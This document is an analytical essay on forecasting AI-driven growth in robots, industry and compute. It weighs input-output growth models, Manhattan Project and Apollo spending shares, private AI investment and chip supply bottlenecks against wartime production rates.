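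Forethought expects growth to speed up after the first doublings because robots get cheaper as manufacturers gain experience. It estimates from cost records in other industries that the growth rate would double after every one to five doublings of the robot population. If the first doubling took one year and the growth rate doubled after every three doublings, the middle value, all later doublings would fit into about five years, until growth reached physical limits. Growth in wartime aircraft output instead slowed, from 3.5x in 1942 to 1.3x in 1944.

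Forethought looks to biology for the eventual limit on growth speed, noting that fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. It first called this an upper bound, but agreed that the true limit could be faster or slower after a commenter objected that superintelligence might design something faster than evolution had. Another commenter thought the note implied a build-up perhaps 2 to 4 times slower than *AI 2027*'s, and Forethought replied that the two did not seem far apart.

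Economic theory supports the basic mechanism. The economists Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating production alone, so that machines can replicate themselves, would dramatically raise growth. The theory doesn't establish that the doubling time would be one year.

### Growth rates from a table of purchases

Forethought credits its factory calculation to Constantin Arnscheidt and Damon Binder, and Binder's model builds on earlier work by Arnscheidt. Because the two one-year estimates are related, their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

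Binder replaces the single ratio for manufacturing with accounts for about 400 American industries. Every five years the Census Bureau asks businesses what they buy and from whom, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis combines the answers into an input-output table. The latest detailed table covers 2017. Each industry's entries list what goes into a dollar's worth of its output. The entries for aluminium smelting include electricity, ore and machining, and those for aircraft include aluminium. Companion tables record the equipment and buildings that each industry holds.

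Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and in 1945 used it to project America's steel needs for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points. Military planners then used it to study how fast industry could mobilise again for a war with the Soviet Union.

A made-up economy with two industries shows how to calculate a growth rate from such a table. To make $1 of machines a year, the machine industry needs $0.80 of machines as equipment and uses $0.20 of electricity. The power industry needs $3 of machines for each $1 of electricity it produces a year. Nothing wears out and nobody consumes anything.

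If machines needed no electricity, each extra dollar of yearly output would require $0.80 of equipment, and output could grow at 1 ÷ 0.8, or 125% a year. But the extra dollar also requires $0.20 of electricity, which takes $0.60 of equipment in power stations to generate. The total is $1.40, so growth falls to 1 ÷ 1.4, or 71% a year. In this economy, 43% of the equipment is in power stations, although electricity is a sixth of output.

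*The AI Industrial Explosion* solves the same problem for all the industries together:

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*

Here *x* is the list of every industry's yearly output. *A* gives the inputs each industry uses up per dollar of output, *D* the replacements for worn-out capital, and *B* the capital each industry needs per dollar of yearly output. All output goes into making other products, replacing worn-out capital or expanding production. Every industry grows at the same rate, *g*, and only one mix of industries can sustain the highest possible *g*.

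The table shows how that rate falls as the model adds costs. Doubling times are in brackets.

| Assumptions, each added to those above | Present working hours | Round-the-clock working |
|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 0.61 a year (14 months) | 0.85 (10 months) |
| Firms pay for robots and computing | 0.56 (15 months) | 0.79 (11 months) |
| Mines and fossil fuels need twice the capital | 0.51 (16 months) | 0.70 (12 months) |
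| Construction and delivery take time | 0.45 (18 months) | 0.59 (14 months) |
| People consume part of the output | 0.23 (36 months) | 0.32 (26 months) |

These are continuous rates, so 0.56 to 0.79 a year is equivalent to multiplying by 1.75 to 2.2 each year. The upper figure is close to the wartime average for aircraft. But aircraft makers could draw workers and metal from the rest of the economy. In this model, the industries that supply the metal grow just as fast.

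The calculation does account for wartime conditions through working hours. The round-the-clock column uses a Census Bureau survey of how much plants could produce in an emergency, with no restrictions on hours, and applies similar adjustments to industries outside manufacturing. Few plants have had to test these estimates. Using them raises the growth rate by about 40%.

### What the growth rate leaves out

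The model assumes that machines can do every job in the required industries. Binder argues that a few exceptions would matter less than they seem to. If people still had to do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could do it, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short.

Omitting specialised components is more serious, because each industry in the table combines many products. In the discussion of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a commenter suggested that advanced chips might be the main bottleneck, since extra money may not quickly expand such a complex supply chain. Binder doubted this because chips are a small part of the capital required. But Binder had not studied the question in detail and accepted that a bottleneck could be "hidden within a larger sector".

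Energy is another difficulty because cheap oil would run short within the first few doublings. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that, at projected 2030 costs, the round-the-clock rate would fall from 0.79 to 0.45 with an all-solar grid and four hours of battery storage, or to 0.50 with an all-nuclear grid. A commenter objected that four hours of storage was not nearly enough for a reliable supply, and Binder agreed.

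The maximum rate also varies by country. With free labour and less detailed tables, it is 0.39 for Germany and 0.68 for France, compared with 0.54 for the United States. Binder found no reliable data for China, where most humanoids are made, but expects a somewhat higher rate there because Chinese industry uses more labour and less capital.

According to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the American economy's maximum growth rate has more than halved since 1947. Manufacturers replaced workers with machines, which raised output per worker but also the capital needed for each unit of output. This is a reason for caution about wartime growth rates, because a 1940s factory could expand with less new equipment than a modern one if it could find the workers. Cheap robot labour could make the older methods attractive again. Choosing the best methods from 1947 onwards, and removing offices and other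 facilities that only human workers need, raises the model's maximum growth rate to between 1 and 2 a year, a doubling every four to eight months.

Design changes could in principle go further. An engineer commenting on the series estimated a doubling time of five weeks for a machine shop, largely by making everything a fifth of its normal size. The estimate assumes that most industrial processes speed up in proportion as they shrink, though the engineer acknowledged that ovens and electric motors do not.

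### Why the first doubling is slow

The maximum growth rate applies to an economy that already has the fastest-growing mix of industries. Machinery makes up 1.1% of American output today and would make up 17% in that mix. Basic metals would rise from 0.6% to about 7%, and construction from about 5% to nearly 20%. Binder therefore also modelled the transition to that mix, using 71 broad industries and an imaginary planner who chooses where to invest.

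The planner can reach any final goal fastest by building up the fast-growing industries first. Machinery and metals can double within months because they start so small. Energy takes longest because it is already a large industry and power stations need a great deal of equipment, so the machinery industry must expand first. Energy is also the best single measure of the economy's physical size, since everything else uses it.

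| Energy output compared with today | Years at present working hours | Years with round-the-clock working |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| 4 times | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| 8 times | 7.7 | 4.9 |

At present operating hours, the first doubling takes 4.3 years, the second 1.9 and the third 1.5. By then the economy has nearly reached its fastest-growing mix. These times include the cost of robots and computing but assume that a new factory or power station starts running as soon as someone pays for it. With round-the-clock operation, an average delay of four to six months lengthens the first doubling from 2.4 years to about 4.

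Reinvestment affects growth less than the delays do, up to a point. With a half-year delay and half of output reinvested, energy doubles in 4.3 years and again in another 2.3. Reinvesting more than about 70% does not speed up growth, because the machinery industry cannot absorb the money. The limited effect of reinvestment is clearer in a simpler version of the model. If investors put 13% of GDP into a fully automated sector, total output doubles in about five years, and if they put in only 0.1%, it still doubles in about twelve.

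The planner's perfect foresight makes these times optimistic, since American officials underestimated how much aluminium their wartime aircraft programme would need. The model also assumes that automation is mature and that investors respond at once. On the other hand, it starts from today's economy, and the economy may produce far more machinery and power by the time full automation is possible.

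A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* questioned whether anyone would want so much output, asking who would buy a car every other day. Others answered that rival powers could spend without limit on arms or ideological projects. Binder's less alarming answer is that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, which is enough demand for at least three doublings. Wartime aircraft production, by contrast, levelled off when the armed forces had most of what they needed.

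### Testing the robot cross-check

The transition model also projects the number of robots. With round-the-clock working, it passes 20 million around the fourth year and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth. As a "sanity check", Binder compares this with Epoch AI's estimates of 5 to 15 million humanoids a year in 2030 and doubling times of 10 to 16 months for established types of robot. Binder concludes that the early part of the ramp is broadly comparable.

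The comparison is between a stock and a flow: the model's 20 million robots in existence and Epoch AI's yearly production rate. It also uses the range that the supply of reducers could support, which is wider than Denain and Rivière's central range of 5 to 10 million.

If humanoid output stayed on its old trend through 2028, then climbed steadily to Epoch AI's central range of 5 to 10 million a year by the end of 2030, manufacturers would have built about 4 to 7 million in the three years after the shock. If output doubled once more in the fourth year, the total would reach 11 to 21 million. The model's forecast of 20 million is near the top of that range, so the two forecasts roughly agree.

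The agreement is less impressive because the forecasts cover different things. Epoch AI's estimate covers the whole world and assumes that people run the factories. Binder's covers only the United States, which makes few of today's humanoids, and assumes that production is fully automated from the start. The robot count also depends on an assumed price of $30,000 per robot. At $60,000, the same spending would buy only 10 million.

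The model also cannot show a shortage of reducers, the shortage that most concerns Epoch AI. It has no separate industry for them, and treats a robot as a mixture of general machinery, electronics, vehicles and electrical equipment. Its planner can therefore expand "machinery" even if the new factories cannot cut precision gears.

Very little of this tests the model against wartime experience. The 5 to 15 million comes from Epoch AI's study of components, and the only wartime-derived figures in Binder's check are the doubling times of 10 to 16 months. These are close to the model's long-run doubling time for robots of about a year, but for unrelated reasons. Epoch AI's doubling times describe how quickly production of one product can grow when demand suddenly rises. In the model's long run, robots double about yearly because every industry, including power and steel, grows at that rate.

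The check also ends in 2030, when Epoch AI's estimates stop, before the model reaches hundreds of millions of robots. Moreover, robots don't limit growth in the model, and they account for only about 1.4% of output in the fastest-growing mix. A more demanding check would compare the model's growth in metals and energy with periods when a country urgently needed more of both. American aluminium output, which the aircraft programme badly needed, took about 15 months to double between 1941 and 1943, and steel output hardly grew. In the model, metals as a group double within months, before accounting for construction delays. The comparison is inexact because wartime steelmakers were already busy and planners mostly diverted their steel to new uses, but it bears more directly on the model's main claim than the robot count does.

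### Reusing existing factories

The war economy increased weapons output partly by taking over civilian plants, and *AI 2027* expects superintelligence to do the same to produce robots. Binder tested a version of this idea by letting the planner dismantle existing buildings and machines and reuse them elsewhere. Even if they kept nearly all of their value after the move, energy output would double at most a few months sooner.

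Two features of the model explain the result. First, it keeps consumption at today's level, so the planner cannot repurpose most of the capital that serves consumers. Second, most of America's roughly $50 trillion of fixed assets is in industries such as housing, shops, offices and healthcare, which are larger than a fast-growing economy would need and whose buildings are poorly suited to manufacturing.

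In 1942, American planners stopped car production altogether, and people kept driving the cars they had. The model counts a car as consumption when someone buys it, so holding purchases steady is a stricter rule than holding living standards steady. But Binder tried letting people postpone purchases of durable goods and found a negligible effect.

The wartime accounts partly support that finding. Consumer spending on durable goods fell by less than a tenth of the amount that war output rose. Most of the cut in civilian output came from investment and other non-war spending, and the model's planner redirects investment from the first day. The model is therefore closer to wartime practice, in terms of total resources, than its fixed consumption suggests.

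But the accounts understate the car industry's contribution. Its engineers, suppliers and machine shops mattered far more to weapons production than car buyers' earlier spending would suggest, and they would matter to robot production for the same reason. Binder's result concerns the time needed to double energy output, which converting car plants would do little to shorten. But a converted plant could make robots years before the economy had twice as much electricity. Forethought expects existing factories to speed up the early growth in robots until manufacturers need new plants.

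The right assumption therefore depends on what the forecaster wants to know. For the first few million robots, the relevant civilian output is car production, which a forecaster should allow to fall. A government in a military race could order this, as in 1942. In a commercial boom, prices would cause some of the same decline. In Binder's account of such a boom, investors outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, and the prices of physical goods rise. Some households would put off buying a car, and carmakers would convert plants if robots were more profitable. The shift would probably be slower and less complete than under a wartime order, because carmakers would keep serving customers who were still willing to pay.

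Fixed consumption is the better assumption for a doubling of the whole industrial economy. Few governments would strip homes and hospitals for materials, and they would gain little by it. Even if a country stopped making cars entirely, it would still have to wait for power stations to be built.

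## National-project spending shares as a guide to attainable compute

Discussions of AI often cite both wartime growth rates and the share of GDP that a country spends on an urgent project. Berg and Ho make the most explicit attempt to convert such a share into an amount of compute.

Berg and Ho's July 2025 estimate followed a recommendation to Congress from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission for a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence. In their scenario, the US government starts such a project, pools private companies' chips, and spends the same share of GDP on compute that the Manhattan Project or Apollo programme received at its peak. They conclude that the project could complete a training run (the computation that produces a model) of 2 × 10²⁹ arithmetic operations by the end of 2027, about 10,000 times as many as were used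 to train GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. They stress that they neither recommend nor predict such a project.

### From dollars to operations

The calculation assumes spending at the larger benchmark, 0.8% of GDP or $244 billion a year, for three years. The project spends 80% of the money on hardware. A dollar buys 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations per second in the first year and 30% more in each later year. The project then runs all the chips for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, at 40% of their rated speed. The total is doubled because the project uses 8-bit numbers, which chips process twice as fast as the 16-bit numbers on which the price figure is based.

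0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ × 8.64 million × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹

The money would buy the equivalent of about 17 million H100s. At the Manhattan Project's peak share of 0.4%, the number of chips and the number of operations would both be half as large.

Berg and Ho reach a similar figure without using a historical share. They estimate from Nvidia's revenue that the AI hardware in the United States was worth about $99 billion in 2025, with chips written down over four years. Extending the revenue trend gives average American spending of about $230 billion a year, enough for 27 million H100-equivalents in total. They estimate the resulting training run at 3 × 10²⁹ operations. It would be about 1.8 × 10²⁹ with the speed and precision assumed in their first calculation, closer to their headline figure.

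Berg and Ho then check whether 27 million H100-equivalents could get enough electricity in one place, the hardest case for the grid. They estimate that the chips would need 7.4 gigawatts (GW), compared with New York City's average use of 5.7 GW. At the power draw of an ordinary H100 server, the same chips would need about 38 GW including cooling. Berg and Ho assume that each year's chips are 40% more energy-efficient than the last, and they also list 40% utilisation among their power assumptions. If they multiplied the power by the utilisation figure, their estimate is too low, because a chip running at 40% of its peak arithmetic rate can still draw most of its rated power. Without that reduction, the project would need 18.5 GW.

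Supplying 7.4 GW looks manageable. Developers already planned to install 8.8 GW of gas-fired capacity in 2027 that had not been planned in 2021. The government could also use the Defense Production Act to give the project priority, similar to the Manhattan Project's AAA rating. Such powers mostly redirect equipment from other buyers, much as wartime planners redirected metal. An earlier Epoch AI report found that power plants above 3 GW take around five years to build.

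### Phasing in the money

The formula assumes spending at the peak share every year, but neither historical project sustained its peak. The 0.8% also covers all of NASA, as Berg and Ho acknowledge. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009) puts Apollo's peak at 0.4% of GDP, the same as the Manhattan Project's. In fiscal year 1966, Apollo received $3.0 billion of the $4.5 billion the report lists for NASA. Those figures imply a peak of about 0.6% for NASA as a whole, so Berg and Ho probably use a broader count of the agency's spending.

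Some writers treat the peak spending share as typical. An article in Lawfare puts both programmes at about 0.4% of GDP a year. At that rate the Manhattan Project would have cost $4.2 billion between 1942 and 1946, nearly twice the actual $2.2 billion. Tunguz, in *Just how much are we spending on AI?*, puts the project at 0.9% of GDP, apparently by counting its entire cost in one year.

Three sources allow a rough reconstruction of the Manhattan Project's yearly costs. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* reports that spending totaled $1.89 billion through the end of 1945 and peaked in 1944. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* puts the rate in mid-1944 at $100 million a month. In February 1945, Under Secretary of War Patterson (1945) recorded in *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* that he had told a House subcommittee the project had spent $1.2 billion so far.

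The Congressional Research Service instead dates the Manhattan Project's spending peak to 1946, which cannot be right for calendar years. Statista's *Monthly expenditure of the Manhattan Project from August 1942 to December 1946* (2023) gives a total of $2.19 billion and a peak in mid-1944. Its figures leave about $300 million for 1946, or 0.13% of that year's GDP.

US GDP was $203 billion in 1943, $224 billion in 1944 and $228 billion in 1945, according to Moneyzine's *How Much Did the Manhattan Project Cost*. A 0.4% share in 1944 is therefore about $0.9 billion. If roughly $0.1 billion of Patterson's total belongs to the first weeks of 1945, the Manhattan Project spent about $0.2 billion before 1944 and about $0.8 billion in 1945. Treating all spending before 1944 as the first year's gives GDP shares of 0.1%, 0.4% and 0.35% for the three years.

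Apollo built up more slowly. Congress decided to fund it in 1961, and spending peaked five years later. The table assumes an even climb to that peak, so a three-year AI project would get only three-fifths of the way there.

| Share of GDP in each of three years | Operations in a 100-day run |
|---|---|
| NASA's peak throughout: 0.8%, 0.8%, 0.8% | 12 × 10²⁸ |
| Manhattan or Apollo peak throughout: 0.4%, 0.4%, 0.4% | 5.9 × 10²⁸ |
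| NASA, climbing evenly: 0.16%, 0.32%, 0.48% | 5.1 × 10²⁸ |
| Manhattan Project, reconstructed: 0.1%, 0.4%, 0.35% | 4.5 × 10²⁸ |
| Apollo alone, climbing evenly: 0.08%, 0.16%, 0.24% | 2.6 × 10²⁸ |

The Manhattan row doesn't depend much on exactly how the spending is divided by year. Patterson's round number may have lagged behind actual spending. If $250 million of the spending assigned to 1945 actually occurred before 1944, the result drops only to 4.2 × 10²⁸, because chips bought earlier are slightly worse.

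How spending builds up affects the date of a training run less than its size. Berg and Ho put a run of 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations about two years ahead of the existing trend, and an earlier Epoch AI report put growth in training compute at 4x a year. At that pace, assuming the Manhattan Project's actual build-up instead of constant spending at NASA's peak shortens the lead by about eight months, and assuming Apollo's build-up shortens it by about thirteen. A national project would still bring large training runs forward, but by roughly a year instead of two.

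The starting date now matters more. A project that began buying at the end of 2026 would have one year of purchases before Berg and Ho's deadline. Even if it spent 0.8% of GDP and bought that year's better chips, it would reach only 5 × 10²⁸ operations unless it also took over machines companies already owned.

### Why a budget doesn't determine deliveries

The Manhattan Project spent most of its money on building factories. *The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) uses an official breakdown to show that 73% went on plant and 27% on operations. Los Alamos, where the bomb was designed, accounted for only 4%. A commenter on Wellerstein's post observed that all the world's central bank reserves could not have bought a gram of plutonium in 1941. No one made it in quantity, so the government first had to pay to build an industry that could.

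Some delays also persisted despite ample funding. In February 1944, congressional leaders gave the War Department what the Congressional Research Service describes as a "blank check". That summer, with spending at its highest, the gaseous diffusion plant at Oak Ridge still lacked a usable barrier, the porous material that separates the two kinds of uranium. According to Atomic Archive, the plant risked becoming an expensive failure. It eventually cost $512 million, more than a quarter of the project's budget. The reactors at Hanford, meanwhile, were short of usable uranium fuel.

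Berg and Ho's formula does not include comparable delays. It converts dollars into compute at a given price, which works if the seller has chips to deliver at that price. If factories can't make enough chips to meet the added demand, the extra money raises prices or takes chips away from other customers. Berg and Ho acknowledge that they left out the effect of higher demand on prices.

Berg and Ho's calculation from Nvidia's revenue avoids the problem by assuming that supply stays on trend. American buyers would spend $230 billion a year anyway, almost as much as the $244 billion the government would spend. If the national project replaces these buyers, it needs few chips beyond those manufacturers were already going to produce. Berg and Ho estimate that putting the chips under one organisation would alone multiply the largest project's compute by 4 to 5, bringing progress forward by about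 a year. If the government instead spent its $244 billion on top of private purchases, total demand would be about double the trend, and the estimate gives no evidence that suppliers could meet it.

This makes the result more believable as a forecast of consolidation, but much less informative about a wartime expansion of production. An American priority order could also do little about factories abroad, where much of the hardware is made. Berg and Ho note that a war, for example over Taiwan, might prompt a national project while making it less likely that Nvidia could supply all the hardware.

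Some of the remaining delays are unrelated to manufacturing. Developers usually run smaller experiments before committing to a much larger training run, and they have to find out what breaks at each new scale. Berg and Ho suggest that this partly explains why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer and needed more human effort than expected.

### Private investment has reached the benchmark

American companies now spend on AI at about the rate that Berg and Ho assigned to an emergency government programme. Juniewicz (2026) estimates in *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP* that AI-related investment was about 0.8% of GDP in the first quarter of 2026, or roughly $250 billion a year. All computing infrastructure accounted for about 1.5% of GDP, up from an average of 0.7% in 2015–2022. A later summary in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts that total at 1.4%.

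AI investment is therefore about twice Apollo's peak share of GDP and about equal to NASA's. Whether it had passed NASA's in 2025 depends on the estimate. The consultant Paul Kedrosky estimated American AI capital spending that year at $312 billion, about 1% of GDP (Wccftech, 2025). He assumed that Nvidia's annualised data-centre revenue of $156 billion was half the American total. That revenue includes sales to other countries, so his estimate is probably too high.

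Juniewicz's narrower estimate is more reliable. It adds US data-centre construction and networking equipment to spending on computers above the 2015–2022 trend. Epoch AI cautions that this above-trend spending may include ordinary business computers, or may miss some AI spending if companies have cut back on other equipment. Neither problem seems large enough to change the comparison with Apollo.

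The AI boom looks far larger beside past national projects when spending is adjusted only for inflation than when it is measured as a share of GDP. TechRadar's *The AI boom is now consuming more money than Apollo* (2026) compares nearly $1.6 trillion of AI investment since 2013 with about $36 billion for the entire Manhattan Project, which makes AI 44 times as expensive. As a share of GDP, a year of AI investment is only about twice the Manhattan Project's peak year. The economy has grown far more than prices have, so a project that took 0.4% of GDP in 1944 looks small in today's dollars. GDP shares better show how much of its income a country gave up, while inflation-adjusted totals better show what the same labour and materials might cost today.

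With private spending already this high, 0.4% or 0.8% of GDP is no use as an upper limit on AI investment, and it was never a good one. The Manhattan Project's first cost estimate was about $148 million, a fifteenth of what the government eventually spent. Its peak share of GDP reflects what one bomb programme turned out to need, and the government might have paid several times more. The benchmark still shows that a country can afford spending on this scale without reorganising its economy.

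Companies may reach financial limits before a government would. Epoch AI found in June 2026 that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. Once it does, further growth in spending depends more on borrowing and outside investors. In an August case study of Anthropic, however, Epoch AI judged that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more compute.

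A government could still gain by pooling chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put the world's AI compute at about 20 million H100-equivalents in May 2026, most of it held by organizations other than the leading developers. If that stock only doubled each year, it would reach about 60 million by the end of 2027, more than twice Berg and Ho's 27 million.

### Total war and *Situational Awareness*

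The Manhattan Project was a small part of the war effort. By Brookings' figures, the United States spent about three times as much on tanks and more than 150 times as much on the whole war. Tunguz puts total American war spending at 37.8% of GDP in 1944, consistent with the War Production Board's estimate that war production made up 40% of output. Using total war instead of the Manhattan Project as the benchmark raises the spending share almost 95-fold.

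Today, 37.8% of GDP would be about $11.5 trillion a year. Under Berg and Ho's formula, three years of spending at that rate would buy more than 800 million H100-equivalents, about 40 times all the AI compute in the world in May 2026. No one could buy that many chips at anything close to the price the formula assumes. The wartime economy could absorb spending on that scale because it was spread across soldiers' pay, food, ships, fuel and thousands of other things, and because planners diverted existing industries. An AI project would concentrate its spending on a few products.

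Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes a political argument based on past emergency spending in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He expects the US government to take charge of developing superintelligence by about 2027 or 2028, and Congress to appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power. His precedents are the Second World War and the Covid pandemic. In the pandemic, Congress approved spending worth more than 10% of GDP within weeks of most officials dismissing the threat.

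Covid relief is good evidence that Congress can find money quickly, but not that compute can be built quickly, since much of the relief was payments to households and businesses that didn't depend on building factories. Aschenbrenner's own account of the atomic bomb project suggests that it started slowly. The government set up a uranium committee in 1939, gave the physicist Enrico Fermi $6,000 after months of delay, and launched a full-scale effort only in December 1941.

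The chapter does not calculate how many chips trillions of dollars would buy. At $1 trillion a year, about 3.3% of GDP, Berg and Ho's formula gives 4.9 × 10²⁹ operations after three years, which would require about 70 million H100-equivalents. Congress could approve that budget quickly, but the project could buy the chips at the assumed price only if chip output grew fast enough.

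## Applying wartime rates to AI chip output

Even in peacetime and without a national project, AI chip output is already growing almost as fast as fighter production did in wartime. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, Josh You and Isabel Juniewicz (2026) estimate that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024. Denain and Rivière's rate for American fighters is 2.8x. A forecaster who treated the fighter rate as a ceiling would seem to be assuming that growth in chip output can barely speed up, however urgent the demand.

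The chip growth rate, like the aircraft rates, depends on the period measured. Epoch AI fitted a trend to quarterly sales from 2022 to 2025 and got 3.3x a year, because that period includes the roughly sixfold growth of 2023. Growth may since have fallen below 2.5x, but Epoch AI finds the evidence for this statistically insignificant. Buyers may have been between chip generations, as Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of its July quarter.

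### More chips and better chips

The comparison with fighters is misleading because fighters were counted individually, regardless of quality, while an H100-equivalent is a unit of performance. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database calculates it by dividing the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform each second by the H100's figure. A Google TPU v7 chip counts as about 2.3 H100s. Compute output therefore rises both when factories make more chips and when each chip gets faster.

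The number of AI chips sold and their combined computing power can grow at very different rates. The entries in Epoch AI's quarterly table add up to 2.25 million chips sold in the third quarter of 2024 and 2.70 million a year later, growth of only 1.2x. Over the same year, their combined computing power rose from 1.36 million to 3.89 million H100-equivalents, or 2.9x. More recently, chip numbers have accounted for more of the growth in computing power for at least one large supplier. Somala and You (2026), in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, report that Broadcom shipped about 65% more of Google's chips in its third fiscal quarter of 2026 than in its second, and twice as much computing power.

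Counting chips has the same flaw as counting planes, because chips have been getting bigger. In AI 2027's compute forecast, Dean expected a Rubin chip to perform six times as many operations as an H100 while using about 2.4 times as much silicon. The remaining factor of 2.5 comes from better technology. Dean therefore measures production by total silicon area, which is the nearest equivalent to the weight of airframes.

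The forecast's growth of about 2.25x a year combines 1.65x from higher chip output, measured in silicon area, with 1.35x from better chips, measured in performance per unit of area. If performance per area has kept improving at 1.35x a year, the current 2.5x implies that silicon output is growing about 1.85x a year, doubling every 13 or 14 months. Aircraft output by weight grew 2.5x a year from 1940 to 1944. Chip factories are therefore expanding more slowly than wartime aircraft plants did, and better designs make up most of the difference.

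Another measure of performance would give a different rate. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li estimates that the amount of work the world's AI chips could do when running AI agents grew 4.6x in the year to mid-2026, while total 8-bit computing power grew 2.6x. Someone interested in how many AI workers the world can run might prefer the faster rate, but it is an even weaker guide to how quickly anyone can build factories.

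### Packaging, memory and wafers

Dean's 1.65x comes from estimating what suppliers could deliver at three stages of production: advanced packaging, high-bandwidth memory, and wafers, the discs of silicon on which the Taiwanese company TSMC makes processors. TSMC also does most of the packaging. A shortage at any stage limits how many chips can be finished.

TSMC had reportedly expanded its packaging capacity 2.5x between 2023 and 2024, and it planned to expand 1.6x a year through 2026. Dean thought it would exceed that plan and expand 2x a year, then divided by 1.2 because newer chips are harder to package and more of them fail. Memory production lines had also grown 2.5x in 2024, and SK Hynix, the largest producer, was projecting 1.6x growth in demand. Dean again assumed 2x growth and made the same adjustment for difficulty.

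Wafers were plentiful by comparison. AI chips used at most 3% of the output of TSMC's two most advanced groups of production lines in 2023, and those lines sometimes ran at only 70% of capacity. Dean calculated that even if AI chip output doubled every year, it would need no more than about 40% of the wafers by 2027. After that, Dean expected wafers to become the limit and slow the growth of chip production from 1.65x to about 1.25x a year, because advanced wafer capacity was growing only about 15% a year. With the usual gain in chip performance, compute output would then grow 1.7x a year, doubling every 16 months.

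In the forecast, AI contributes only a little to improving chips. In the scenario, AI systems do much of the research at leading companies by 2027, but Dean expected most of that effort to go elsewhere. Specialised designs raise average performance per area in 2027 to 2.4 times the H100's, compared with 2.2 times on the existing trend.

### How the forecast has done so far

In April 2025, Dean forecast that chipmakers would produce 11 million H100-equivalents that year. Estimated sales were about 14.2 million, which is 29% above the forecast and 2.7 times the 5.3 million sold in 2024. That total combines 9.7 million for the first three quarters, from Epoch AI's table, with about 4.5 million for the fourth, from Voronoi's *Ranked*, a chart of sales by company. Most of Epoch AI's individual estimates could be wrong by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, so it is uncertain how far sales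 exceeded the forecast.

Sales from 2022 through 2025 total about 21 million H100-equivalents, compared with 18 million in the forecast. Epoch AI's figure for May 2026, used earlier to judge what a national project could pool, is about 20 million. It probably leaves out most 2026 sales, since it is so close to the total through 2025.

Dean forecast AI chip production of 25 million for 2026. The world's total was about 12.6 million in mid-2025, so Li's growth of 2.6x would bring it to roughly 33 million by mid-2026. That implies sales of about 12 million in the first half of 2026. If second-half sales were the same, the year's total would be just below Dean's forecast, and further growth would take it above.

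| Stage | Dean's expectation | Evidence from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced packaging | 2x a year, or 1.65x after allowing for difficulty | Capacity grew about 1.9x |
| High-bandwidth memory | 2x a year, or 1.65x after allowing for difficulty | Market grew about 1.9x by value |
| Advanced wafers | Not a limit until after 2027 | AI chips used about 12% of supply |

The packaging row uses the midpoints of industry estimates collected by Epoch AI, which rise from about 37,500 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to 70,000 a month at the end of 2025. The memory row uses the manufacturer Micron's estimates of the whole market, $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025. Some of that rise may reflect higher prices. Packaging and memory both seem to have grown faster than the 1.6x in the companies' plans and almost as fast as Dean's 2x.

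Dean also picked the right bottlenecks. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), packaging was the main constraint in late 2024 and early 2025. Memory became the main constraint as TSMC expanded, and the industry expects the memory shortage to last through 2027.

### Chip output after a demand shock

Suppose a demand shock hits at the end of 2027, as in Epoch AI's robot scenario, and manufacturers make 60 million H100-equivalents that year, as Dean forecasts. The table below shows output over the next three years under different readings of the wartime evidence. Denain and Rivière found that past shocks multiplied yearly growth by the ratios used here, 1.4 and 2.2. Performance per area improves 1.35x a year in every row except the present trend, which continues the 2.5x growth in compute.

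| Case | Chip output, annual multiplier | Compute output, annual multiplier | H100-equivalents made in 2030 | Total at the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shock, wafers limit growth | 1.25x | 1.7x | 290 million | 660 million |
| No shock, Dean's rate to 2027 continues | 1.65x | 2.2x | 660 million | 1.2 billion |
| Ratio of 1.4 on 1.25x | 1.75x | 2.4x | 790 million | 1.4 billion |
| No shock, present trend continues | about 1.85x | 2.5x | 940 million | 1.6 billion |
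| Ratio of 1.4 on 1.65x | 2.3x | 3.1x | 1.8 billion | 2.7 billion |
| Ratio of 2.2 on 1.25x | 2.75x | 3.7x | 3.1 billion | 4.2 billion |
| Fighter rate as a ceiling on chips | 2.8x | 3.8x | 3.2 billion | 4.4 billion |
| Ratio of 2.2 on 1.65x | 3.6x | 4.9x | 7.1 billion | 8.9 billion |

Output in 2030 differs by a factor of 24 between the first and last rows, and the total stock differs by a factor of 13. Among the four rows that use a ratio, output varies by a factor of nine. Changing the ratio from 1.4 to 2.2 changes output by a factor of 3.9, and changing the underlying growth rate changes it by a factor of 2.3.

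The result also depends on which quantity the ceiling limits. Applied to chip production, the fighter rate allows 3.2 billion H100-equivalents in 2030. A forecaster who mistakenly applied it to compute as a whole would get 1.3 billion, because the ceiling would then also have to cover improvements in chip design. The ratios avoid this problem because multiplying chip growth by 1.4 and then accounting for the performance gain gives the same answer as multiplying compute growth by 1.4.

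Multiplying Dean's wafer-limited rate by 1.4 produces less compute than the present trend does without a shock. In that case, a surge in demand on the scale of Soviet tank production would not quite make up for the shortage of wafers.

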